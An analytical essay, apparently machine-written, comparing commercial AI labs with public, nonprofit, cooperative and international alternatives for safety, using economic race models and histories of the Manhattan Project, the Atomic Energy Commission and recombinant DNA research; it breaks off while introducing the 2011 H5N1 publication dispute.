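# Can AI research be organised safely outside the market? Public, charitable and cooperative institutions compared with commercial labs

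## How profit could affect safety, and what could take its place

Commercial companies build most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Investors who expect a return pay for the work, and the companies compete to sell the results. Some researchers and lawyers think this arrangement makes the technology more dangerous than it needs to be, and have proposed doing some or all of the research in public laboratories, charities, cooperatives or international bodies. Others answer that governments and charities face their own pressures, and that companies have decent reasons to be careful because they can lose customers or be taken to court.

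"Safer" is a vague word, so it helps to look at particular decisions. A *safety tradeoff* is a choice in which more testing or protection would take time or money or reduce capability, as when a lab finds a fault in a model a week before the planned launch. A *release decision* is the choice to publish, sell, restrict or withhold a model or a research result. In AI, it often concerns the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, and nobody can recall them once they are released. *Transparency* means disclosing how a developer built, tested and used a system, so that outsiders can check it. These aims can conflict, since a laboratory that publishes everything is transparent but may also give strangers a dangerous tool.

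### Who pays, and who can dismiss the people in charge

Market incentives are the pressures an organisation faces from investors, competitors and the need for revenue. Every alternative to the ordinary company weakens some of these pressures and replaces them with others.

| Kind of organisation | Who funds it | Who can dismiss its leaders | What it is rewarded for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial lab: a developer that raises money from investors who expect a return | Investors, then customers | A board that shareholders elect | Revenue, growth, a lead over rivals |
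| Public benefit corporation: a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests | Investors, then customers | Usually a board that shareholders elect | Much the same, plus whatever weight directors give the purpose |
| Nonprofit: may earn money but may not pay profits to owners | Donors, grants, fees | Its own board, which usually picks its successors | Satisfied donors and a good name |
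| Cooperative: its members own and govern it, usually with one vote each | Members, sometimes grants | A board that members elect | Service to members |
| Public research body: a national laboratory or state university, for example | Mainly government | Officials or a governing board | Results that officials and fellow scientists value |
| International body: several states set it up by agreement | Member states | A council of the members' delegates | Results that enough members value to go on paying |

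These types of institution overlap, since a public benefit corporation that raises money from investors is also a commercial lab, whatever its stated mission. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) put most weight on who controls the board. They therefore expect little from the benefit corporation, because its directors can treat the public purpose as a pretext and the legal form contains little to stop them. A nonprofit board answers to no shareholders and to almost nobody else, so there may be no one to remove members who turn out to be incompetent or misguided. McDonnell and Rozenshtein add that a nonprofit lab will struggle to raise capital and may be so cautious that it delays real benefits. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, is the obvious example.

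Cooperatives give votes to people with a stake other than capital, such as employees or customers, whose interests may differ from the public's. A cooperative of AI users, for example, might well vote for a faster model with fewer restrictions. Public bodies answer to officials, who answer to voters, but voters have many other concerns and cannot judge work that the state keeps secret. A council of member states makes it harder for one government to use the research for its own purposes, but it also slows decisions.

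Some supporters of public institutions want them to operate alongside companies rather than replace them. Schneier on Security's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* argues for government-funded models as a counterweight to corporate ones. These models would set a standard of price, quality and ethical practice for private firms to match.

### Arguments about the market

A standard result in the economics of product safety is that markets lead companies to spend about the right amount on safety, without anyone telling them to, when companies and buyers both know how dangerous a product is and buyers care. Buyers will then pay less for the dangerous version or refuse it. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, start from this result and examine where AI departs from it.

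Most customers of an AI company cannot check whether its models are safe, just as passengers cannot inspect aviation software. Checking is particularly difficult because neural networks' decisions are hard to explain. Customers who cannot tell a safe model from a risky one will not pay extra for the safe one.

Harm to third parties is a separate problem that better-informed buyers would not solve. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians who had no part in the purchase. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the same reasoning to systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, where the victims are harmed but the developer does not pay for it. Catastrophic risk is the extreme case, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Once the damage exceeds that amount, any further damage costs its shareholders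 nothing.

Competition can also discourage caution, because a developer that holds back a model for more tests may lose customers to one that does not, as the *International AI Safety Report* observes. One of the 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expected market forces to push firms into releases even when their own staff thought outsized harm was probable. This forecast assumes that speed is very valuable, which Askell and colleagues concede may not be true. Late entrants to a market can learn from the leader's mistakes and face less uncertainty about regulation, and they often do better as a result.

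The first argument for market incentives is liability, since courts can make a company pay for the harm it does. The second is reputation. Another respondent in the expert survey thought that developers would want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the American nuclear accident of 1979, because of the backlash from the public and regulators. The same comments include a suggestion that developers could form a mutual insurer, a company owned by its policyholders, and police one another through it. This would add a cooperative to a commercial industry without changing who owns the labs.

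Customers also give commercial labs some reason to make their models safer. A bank that builds its services on a model needs it to behave predictably, and will pay for that. But predictability for customers is only part of safety, because a model can serve the bank faultlessly and still help someone else plan a cyberattack.

Competing developers can also expose one another's faults in a way that a single national laboratory cannot. In a 2025 pilot, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Felstead (2025) cites the pilot in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* as a form of cooperation that the law should encourage. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may now discourage such cooperation. For example, an agreement between labs to pause together could look like an agreement to restrict output. Legislators could remove this obstacle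 by changing that law, without changing who owns the labs.

The last argument for private ownership is that a government that owns the leading laboratory has to inspect its own work. McDonnell and Rozenshtein, who are otherwise sceptical of for-profit AI, warn that governments in an arms race could become the most dangerous actors and would have little desire to regulate themselves.

Even *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might destroy civilisation, does not claim that competition always lowers safety, since liability and the value of reliable systems can change the result. The effect probably depends on the type of harm. Liability and reputation should work fairly well against failures that are frequent, traceable to one company and small enough for that company to pay for. They offer much less protection against a rare disaster, where the victims are strangers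 to the company and it might not survive to compensate them.

### What economists say about ownership

In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that nonprofits exist in a market economy because some buyers cannot check what they have paid for. A donor who pays for food relief in a distant country, for example, will probably never learn whether the food arrived. A profit-making supplier could deliver less and keep the difference, so a donor who knows this hesitates to pay. Hansmann called this *contract failure*. A nonprofit cannot distribute its surplus to owners, so its managers gain less by cheating, and the donor has some reason to trust it.

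Much of this theory seems to apply to AI, where buyers cannot check safety either. But *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* objects that the theory fits donors far better than customers, and most users of AI are customers. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not in general more trustworthy, partly because comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain by cheating is the wrong test. Managers who cannot take a profit may still want a larger budget, a higher salary or credit for a discovery. The people whom an AI accident would hurt may also be neither donors nor customers, in which case no supplier, nonprofit or otherwise, earns anything by winning their trust.

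*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a contractor. If a contract could cover every eventuality, the choice would make no difference, because the government could impose the same duties on an employee as on a company. Ownership matters when something happens that the contract doesn't cover, because the owner then decides what to do.

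In the model, a manager can put effort x into cutting costs and effort y into improving quality, and each unit of effort costs 1. Cutting costs saves c(x) but damages quality by b(x). Improvements are worth β(y) after their own costs. A prime mark means the gain or loss from a little more effort. The results for the three cases are as follows.

- For society as a whole, the best amount of cost cutting satisfies c′(x) − b′(x) = 1, and the best amount of improvement satisfies β′(y) = 1.
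- A private owner needs no permission to cut costs and does not bear the damage, so the owner continues until c′(x) = 1, which is too far. Improvements need extra money from the government. The two sides split the gain, so ½β′(y) = 1, and the owner improves too little.
- A public manager needs permission for both, and the government can replace the manager and keep part of the idea. If λ is the share of the gain that depends on this particular manager, the conditions become (λ/2)(c′(x) − b′(x)) = 1 and (λ/2)β′(y) = 1. The damage now counts. But the manager has a weak incentive to do anything, good or bad.

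Private provision therefore always costs less in this model, and its quality may be higher or lower. Public provision is clearly better when the damage from cost cutting nearly cancels the savings, and either improvements matter little or public employees have about as much reason to make them as contractors do. Hart and colleagues thought prisons came close to meeting these conditions. The contract for one private detention centre in New Jersey specified the types of worker to hire, but the company was able to hire former warehouse guards without breaching it. When a riot broke out there in 1995, the guards ran away.

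Governments are not the main buyers of AI, but Hart and colleagues note that regulation can also be read as an incomplete contract, so their argument can still apply. AI seems to meet the condition about damage. A company can shorten a test, or run it on easier cases, and still comply with every written rule, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a new model might fail. The damage could also exceed the savings many times over, a case that Hart and colleagues exclude by assumption and that would strengthen the argument for public ownership. Competition can't be relied on to solve the problem, because AI looks more like hospital care than private schooling. Hart and colleagues expect competition to discipline private schools, because parents can recognise a good one, but to do less for hospitals, because patients often cannot tell when a hospital has saved money by giving them worse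 care.

AI fails the condition about improvement, because better models and better safety methods matter a great deal, and a public salary scale probably doesn't reward either as strongly as a company does. Hart and colleagues favour private firms for weapons design for this reason, and because a buyer can write performance requirements into the contract. They would still keep the armed forces public, because the private owner of a nuclear arsenal could hold the country to ransom, whereas a government can dismiss a suspect general before anything happens. Frontier AI resembles weapons design while engineers are still improving a model, but it would become more like the arsenal if its owner could use it to threaten a government. Ownership would matter less if regulators could specify what a safe model must do, test for it reliably and enforce it.

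All this assumes that the government acts in the public interest. When Hart and colleagues drop that assumption, they find that corrupt politicians privatise too much, while politicians who hand out jobs to supporters privatise too little. They also insist on separating ownership from competition, since two public laboratories can compete with each other and a private one can be a monopoly.

### A model of the race

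A race here is a contest in which each party gains by moving first and so is tempted to cut safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is called *enmity*. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

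When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that formula exceeds 1. With µ = 1, e = 1 and two teams, safety is 0.5 and disaster follows half the time. With five teams, it follows 80% of the time. With two teams and e = 0.5, both teams choose full safety and there is no risk of disaster.

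If the same two teams with e = 1 can see each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster rises from a half to two-thirds, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts more corners. So transparency about progress can make a race more dangerous, even where transparency about safety would help.

A smaller example shows the temptation more clearly. Two labs each decide whether to test their model. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one skips the tests, it has a 90% chance of winning. The chance of disaster is 1% if the winner tested and 20% if it skipped. These probabilities are invented, but the payoffs are those of Armstrong and colleagues.

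| What happens | Lab's payoff if e = 1 | Lab's payoff if e = 0 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 0.495 | 0.99 | 1% |
| The lab skips, its rival tests | 0.72 | 0.819 | 18.1% |
| The lab tests, its rival skips | 0.099 | 0.819 | 18.1% |
| Both skip | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |

When e = 1, a lab values only its own safe win. If its rival tests, the lab has a 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 chance of a safe win by skipping tests, compared with 0.495 by testing. If the rival skips, the chances are 0.4 and 0.099. Skipping is better in both cases, so both labs skip and each has a 0.4 chance, although each would have had 0.495 if both had tested. When e = 0, neither lab gains by skipping, so both testing is a stable outcome.

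When e is above about 0.43, a lab does better to skip testing whatever its rival does. Between roughly 0.06 and 0.43, a lab does best to copy its rival. Either both labs test or both skip, depending on what each expects of the other, and neither gains by switching alone. In that range, credible evidence that a rival is testing might be enough to get a lab to test too.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired players chose in each round between safe development and a faster, better-paid option that built up a personal risk of a setback. The results did not support either preregistered hypothesis. Players took no fewer chances when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. An exploratory analysis of 338 players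 found that they were more likely to choose the unsafe option just after an opponent had done so. Players who had fallen behind also seemed more likely to choose it, though that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Every player was in a race, so the experiment cannot show how the same people would have behaved outside one.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much of the danger from AI development comes from competition for commercial leadership and how much from each lab bearing only part of the risk it creates. In Gan's model, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months. A common rule would extend that to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The 75% is a scenario assumption, not a forecast. With that starting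 risk, competition for leadership accounts for about 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule; with a starting risk of 25%, it accounts for 44%. Restraint by a single lab achieves much less than a rule that binds them all, so founding one cautious nonprofit would be a poor substitute for a common rule. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but it doesn't limit the speed of development, so the race in Gan's model would continue as before.

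Gan also finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and the race would slow to the coordinated pace. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' result about information, because a lab that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, but loses that reason if it has everything the rival has. In practice, labs publish more slowly and less completely than in Gan's scenario, and publication carries the release risks already described.

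Profit can raise enmity, e. Investors who have paid for a lead lose much of their money if another company takes the market, however safe that company's product. An organisation that cares only about a good outcome should be content for somebody else to produce it. In this spirit, OpenAI pledges in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to the goal first, and to assist it instead. A company can lower e without changing its owners by promising to share the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies such a promise using an extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model. But enmity does not require shareholders, since a university scientist who badly wants to be first has some too.

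Enmity may be strongest between states. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) fear that competition between the United States and China will weaken safety practices. They cite the congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first, though they do not think China is yet committed to such a race. Modellers disagree about whether the danger itself could deter governments from racing. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it cannot. A catastrophe would strike both sides whoever caused it, so the risk does not affect their choice, and they race for fear of coming second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also counts the loser's subordination as a harm, but it treats loss of control as a risk that can outweigh the benefit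 of winning, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. A government that took over all its country's labs would reduce the number of teams in the race, which lowers the risk in most versions of the model. But if it did so to beat another government, it could increase enmity among the remaining teams.

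## The US atomic programme: public research under secrecy and rivalry

The US government funded the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and the army ran it. The project had no investors or customers, but many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. It is therefore an example of a race without a market, whereas AI development usually involves both.

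### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley under J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything seen on Earth, and asked whether the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later led the project's theorists, told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Oppenheimer reported the concern to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe did a first calculation and found the reaction extremely unlikely.

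The calculation compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen heats the air at a given temperature with the rate at which radiation from fast electrons carries energy away. The reaction can spread only if the heating is faster. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed that every sufficiently energetic collision caused fusion and that each fusion released as much energy as any likely reaction could. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 essay, explains that even on these assumptions the air always loses energy at least 1.6 times as fast as it gains it. The ratio is that low only at billions of degrees, and a bomb would have to heat a sphere of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature to start the process. The first bomb, tested in New Mexico in July 1945, was about 100 million times too weak.

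Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in 1946. In the passages quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they conclude that no self-sustaining chain of reactions is likely to start at any temperature. They are less confident in their closing paragraph, where they allow that the air might burn in some way they had not considered and call for more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. The report remained secret until 1973, according to Nautilus.

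It is doubtful that anyone agreed on an acceptable risk beforehand. The claim that they did comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who reported that Compton would let the project continue only if the chance of ignition was below three in a million. Horgan gives Buck's figure as one in three million. Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, notes that many of the quotations in Buck's interview repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place. Bethe said that Buck had misunderstood, that ignition was impossible, and that Compton never saw the calculations. But Bethe had earlier been slightly more cautious, telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported.

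Compton also recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. In the race model, this preference corresponds to enmity below 1, which gives a leader a reason to stop and check.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the scientists with checking but criticises the conditions. Secrecy ruled out outside review, the scientists wanted the bomb to succeed, and a few people in one country settled a question that concerned everybody. Ord suggests that the project could at least have asked a second team to analyse the problem independently and a "red team" to make the best case for stopping. Given the size of the margin, outside reviewers would very probably have agreed with the result. But if the scientists had been careless, nobody outside would have known there was anything to check.

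### The Franck Report

Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the bomb was ready. The next month seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote to the government to argue against using the bomb on Japan without warning (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945, *The Franck Report*). They thought that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics. Safety would therefore depend on an international agreement, and other countries were unlikely to trust a government that had secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly used it. They proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States could use the bomb with the approval of the United Nations and its own public.

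The report also argues that if no agreement was possible, the first explosion would start an arms race, and the United States would do better to delay it while building up its stockpile.

Franck and colleagues expected officials to object that taxpayers had spent so much on the bomb that Congress and the public would want a return. They replied that Americans had accepted large stocks of poison gas that the army never used. The objection resembles the pressure investors put on a company, although the programme could not make a profit.

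Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide falsely told him that Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was out of town, and it is uncertain whether Stimson ever read the report, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton had attached a note complaining that the scientists ignored the lives that using the bomb might save. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb’s power* (2016), however, says that Stimson responded by asking a panel of four scientists for its view. Compton was on the panel, along with Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence.

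In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues answered that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and that scientists had no special competence in political or military questions. On 1 June, the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson, had already recommended using the bomb without warning, and it confirmed this on 21 June. The government allowed the Franck Report to be published in 1946, but only with cuts.

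The panel may have been right about the demonstration. But the objectors could appeal only to the small circle that had already decided, because telling anyone else about the bomb was a crime.

### The plutonium injections

Between 1945 and 1947, project researchers injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, six with uranium and five with polonium. None of the patients could expect any medical benefit. The researchers wanted to protect the workers who handled these materials. If they knew how quickly people excrete plutonium, for example, they could test a worker's urine and estimate how much remained in the body.

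President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments reported in 1995. It concluded that the patients who received polonium had probably consented, but that the others probably had not and the experiments on them were unethical. One member disagreed with this reading of the evidence. The committee could not establish that the plutonium had physically harmed anyone, and it accepted that the results are still used to protect nuclear workers. The uranium experiment at Rochester, New York, was worse in one respect, because the doctors raised the dose until they could detect slight damage.

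The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over from the army in January 1947. Its officials soon learned of the injections and kept them secret, for reasons that ACHRE found had nothing to do with national security. One official warned in a memo that publication could expose the government to "a devastating lawsuit". In the same year the commission's general manager ruled that future experiments must offer patients some hope of benefit and have their informed consent. But the commission would declassify only past experiments that met the new standard, so it hid those the public had most reason to know about. When it studied survivors again in 1973, it concealed the purpose from them and misled the families of patients who had died.

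Liability, which is supposed to make organisations careful, came too late to prevent the experiments and gave officials a reason to hide them. Their power to classify documents let them do so. A company might have been tempted to do the same, but it could not have made disclosure a crime.

The new rules did not work reliably either. From 1953 to 1957 the commission's Oak Ridge laboratory and a Boston hospital injected uranium into eleven more patients. One arrived unconscious, and the hospital never identified the patient, so nobody can have given consent.

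### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the commission tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its scientists had predicted a yield equal to 5 million tonnes of TNT, but the actual yield was about three times as large. As Ord explains, the designers had counted on lithium-6 to fuel the explosion and treated lithium-7 as inert. But the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

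Fallout reached the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utrik, an American weather station, and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, with 23 men aboard. The navy did not evacuate Rongelap until about two days later. On 11 March the commission announced that 28 Americans and 236 islanders had been unexpectedly exposed to some radiation, and that there were no burns. Many of the islanders soon developed burns. The boat reached Japan on 14 March with its crew already ill, and a Japanese newspaper broke the story. At the end of the month the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, admitted that the yield had been about double the estimate, but wrongly suggested that the boat had been inside the danger zone. One of the boat's crew died in September. The commission did not publish an account of how far dangerous fallout could spread until February 1955.

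Ord uses Bravo to question the ignition check, since both calculations came from the same community of scientists, and they had more time and knowledge for the one they got wrong. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Bravo designers wanted a best estimate, whereas Teller and the others deliberately exaggerated the danger at each step. But exaggerating the reactions they considered doesn't help if they left out the dangerous one. The Bravo designers made that mistake with lithium-7, and the 1946 report left open the possibility of a similar omission.

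### A regulator that was also a promoter

At first the Atomic Energy Commission owned nearly everything nuclear in the United States. A 1954 law allowed private companies to own reactors, and required the commission both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. Strict safety rules would have raised the cost of the plants it was trying to get companies to build.

By the 1960s critics were saying that the Atomic Energy Commission put promoting nuclear power ahead of regulating it. In 1964 and 1965 the commission's experts updated an old study of the worst possible reactor accident and estimated much greater damage than before, because reactors had become larger. The commission did not publish the update until 1973. At hearings that began in 1972, some of its own specialists testified that they doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work as the commission assumed.

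The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing and inspection of civilian plants, and another agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and weapons. Ownership of the reactors did not change. The presidential inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 still found traces of the old commission's promotional attitude towards nuclear power in the new regulator. The weapons plants stayed largely under the supervision of the department that ran them. In its summary of the 1995 radiation inquiry, the American Institute of Physics reported that federal agencies were still often responsible for their own oversight.

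### Rivalry, secrecy or public ownership?

The Americans hurried because of their rivalry with Germany, and they hurried more because they did not know how far Germany had got. Germany had given up on building a bomb in 1942, and Ord thinks that some of the American scientists might have stopped work if they had known. In 1943 a few of them began planning radioactive poisons for use against an enemy's food supply, because they wrongly feared that Germany was doing the same. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, knowing a rival's progress increases the danger only if the rival is close, and news that the rival has dropped out should reduce it.

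Rivalry between scientists mattered before governments were much involved. In March 1939 Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi met in New York to decide whether to publish work suggesting that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi wanted to publish but accepted the majority's decision to wait. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and by late April the news was out. Although none of these scientists was selling anything, one team's decision to publish was enough to end the others' attempt at secrecy.

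Because of secrecy, nobody outside the programme could review the ignition calculation or support Franck, and the injections stayed hidden for so long. Secrecy didn't even keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, which obtained the design through spies and tested its own bomb in 1949.

Public ownership can still be blamed for a conflict of interest. The same agency made the bombs, judged their safety and decided what the public could know. A private owner that regulated itself would have the same conflict, but a government normally oversees private owners. The injections are harder to blame on ownership, because doctors in the 1940s often experimented on patients without asking them, and university hospitals carried out the work.

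The usual defence is that the war was exceptional. This is a reasonable defence of the decisions made from 1942 to 1945, when the scientists had good reason to think that delay might let Hitler get the bomb first. It is a weak defence of the injections, since ACHRE found that security might have justified hiding the names of substances but not deceiving patients. It does not apply to the cover-up of 1947, Castle Bravo or the misleading of families in 1973, which all happened in peacetime. The Cold War gave the US a new rival, and an agency used to working in secret had little reason to stop.

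### How far the comparison with AI holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They usually justify the comparison by the scale of the possible harm and because both technologies have civilian and military uses. The differences are also well known. AI is software, which is easier to copy and harder to monitor than uranium, and it changes faster. Private companies lead its development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from the start. There is also no agreement about the danger of AI comparable to the agreement about nuclear weapons that followed Hiroshima.

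Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful despite these differences, because a nuclear policy that would fail for AI is also instructive. This seems right for secrecy. Hatz cites Ord's argument that AI developers should not rely on secrecy to preserve their lead and postpone safety work until they are close to a powerful system. Ideas leaked even from Los Alamos, so rivals would be close behind and there would be little time for that work.

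The ignition story is a weaker comparison for AI. In 2026 Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, cited it as a case of people running a test that they thought might destroy the world, and warned that competition with China could lead to similar risks with AI. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* objects that, before they tested anything, the physicists had satisfied themselves that ignition would not happen. They could do this because they understood the forces involved and could put a limit on what they had not measured. AI developers cannot similarly calculate how a new model will behave, so they depend more on tests and on outsiders who can repeat them.

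The history of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, may be more useful here than that of the bomb. Several of the studies in Hatz's review recommend a single outside body with the power to audit AI developers, and some look to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model. Nationalising the labs would make it harder to keep such a body independent. But even a government that owns no labs can have the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest if it wants its country's AI companies to win and must also decide whether their models are safe.

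## Recombinant DNA and influenza research: how public science decided what to do and publish

University biologists also rely largely on public money, but they compete to publish, and the law seldom stops them from discussing a danger openly. In the 1970s they learned to combine genes from different species and had to decide whether some experiments were too risky to do. In 2011 two teams made a deadly influenza virus more contagious, which led to an argument over whether to publish the details.

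### The pause of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working on it with genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that another biologist, Robert Pollack, worried that such genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put them there, but he postponed the work because he could not be certain that the laboratory's staff were safe. Many people entering the field were biochemists, who thought of viruses as reagents and had never learned the precautions microbiologists take.

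By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had inserted new genes into *E. coli* and shown that they worked. Other scientists asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. In a letter to the journal *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to write rules. They admitted that they had very little evidence of actual danger and that the pause would mean giving up some worthwhile experiments.

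Many scientists protested against the pause, but according to the National Library of Medicine all of them complied. Time's *Doomsday* compares it with the physicists' attempt in 1939 to keep atomic data secret, which failed as soon as one team published. The biologists probably had an easier task. Cohen and Boyer signed the letter themselves, so the field's leaders were pausing too, and nobody would fall behind if everyone complied. The pause was also due to be reviewed within months, and scientists could still publish work they had already done.

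The research did involve some commercial interests. Stanford and the University of California applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the pause, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies.

### What Asilomar settled

About 150 scientists (134 by *Time*'s count) met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. The organisers also invited lawyers and 16 journalists. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, recommended that most of the work resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk. Precautions would be strict at first and change as evidence came in. The riskier experiments would need both sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The statement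 advised postponing a few experiments, including any with highly dangerous organisms or with genes for toxins.

The participants agreed to give the weakened bacteria to any researcher who wanted them. A company that had developed them might well have charged for them or kept them for itself.

The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. The statement warns that large-scale use in industry, medicine and farming might eventually cause serious problems, but it defers most of them. Most participants also wanted to do the experiments they were judging. Berg and colleagues conceded that molecular biologists did not normally study how bacteria survive outside the laboratory, and would need help from people who did.

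### Rules that came with the grant

NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and compulsory showers, and three levels of biological containment. At the middle biological level, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory.

Congress never turned these rules into law, but scientists were already used to taking direction from NIH committees, and NIH could enforce the rules by withholding grants because it paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA research. It used this power in 1981, when it withdrew grants from Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without the university's approval.

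The guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money. From 1980 NIH let them register their work voluntarily, and most of those doing this research seem to have followed the rules. They had reasons to, since many of their scientists came from universities and a visible accident could have revived the bills that Congress had dropped. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance in 1977 that applied to companies as well as universities, although the National Library of Medicine reports that none of the federal, state or local proposals became law.

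In March 1977 Berg said on television that calling for the pause had been right at the time, but that he was unsure he would do it again, according to the history of science magazine Distillations. NIH began to relax the guidelines the next year, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. This was mainly because the weakened bacteria had proved as feeble as their designers hoped and nobody had fallen ill from a recombinant organism. The historian Susan Wright has argued that fear of losing ground to foreign laboratories and to industry mattered too. Both explanations could be true, and it would be hard to separate them because the evidence of safety and the commercial interest grew in the same years.

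### Whether to publish the H5N1 studies

H5N1 is a bird influenza virus. By 2011 it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from one person to another. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily between people. NIH helped to fund both. Each team produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Fouchier's team sent its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

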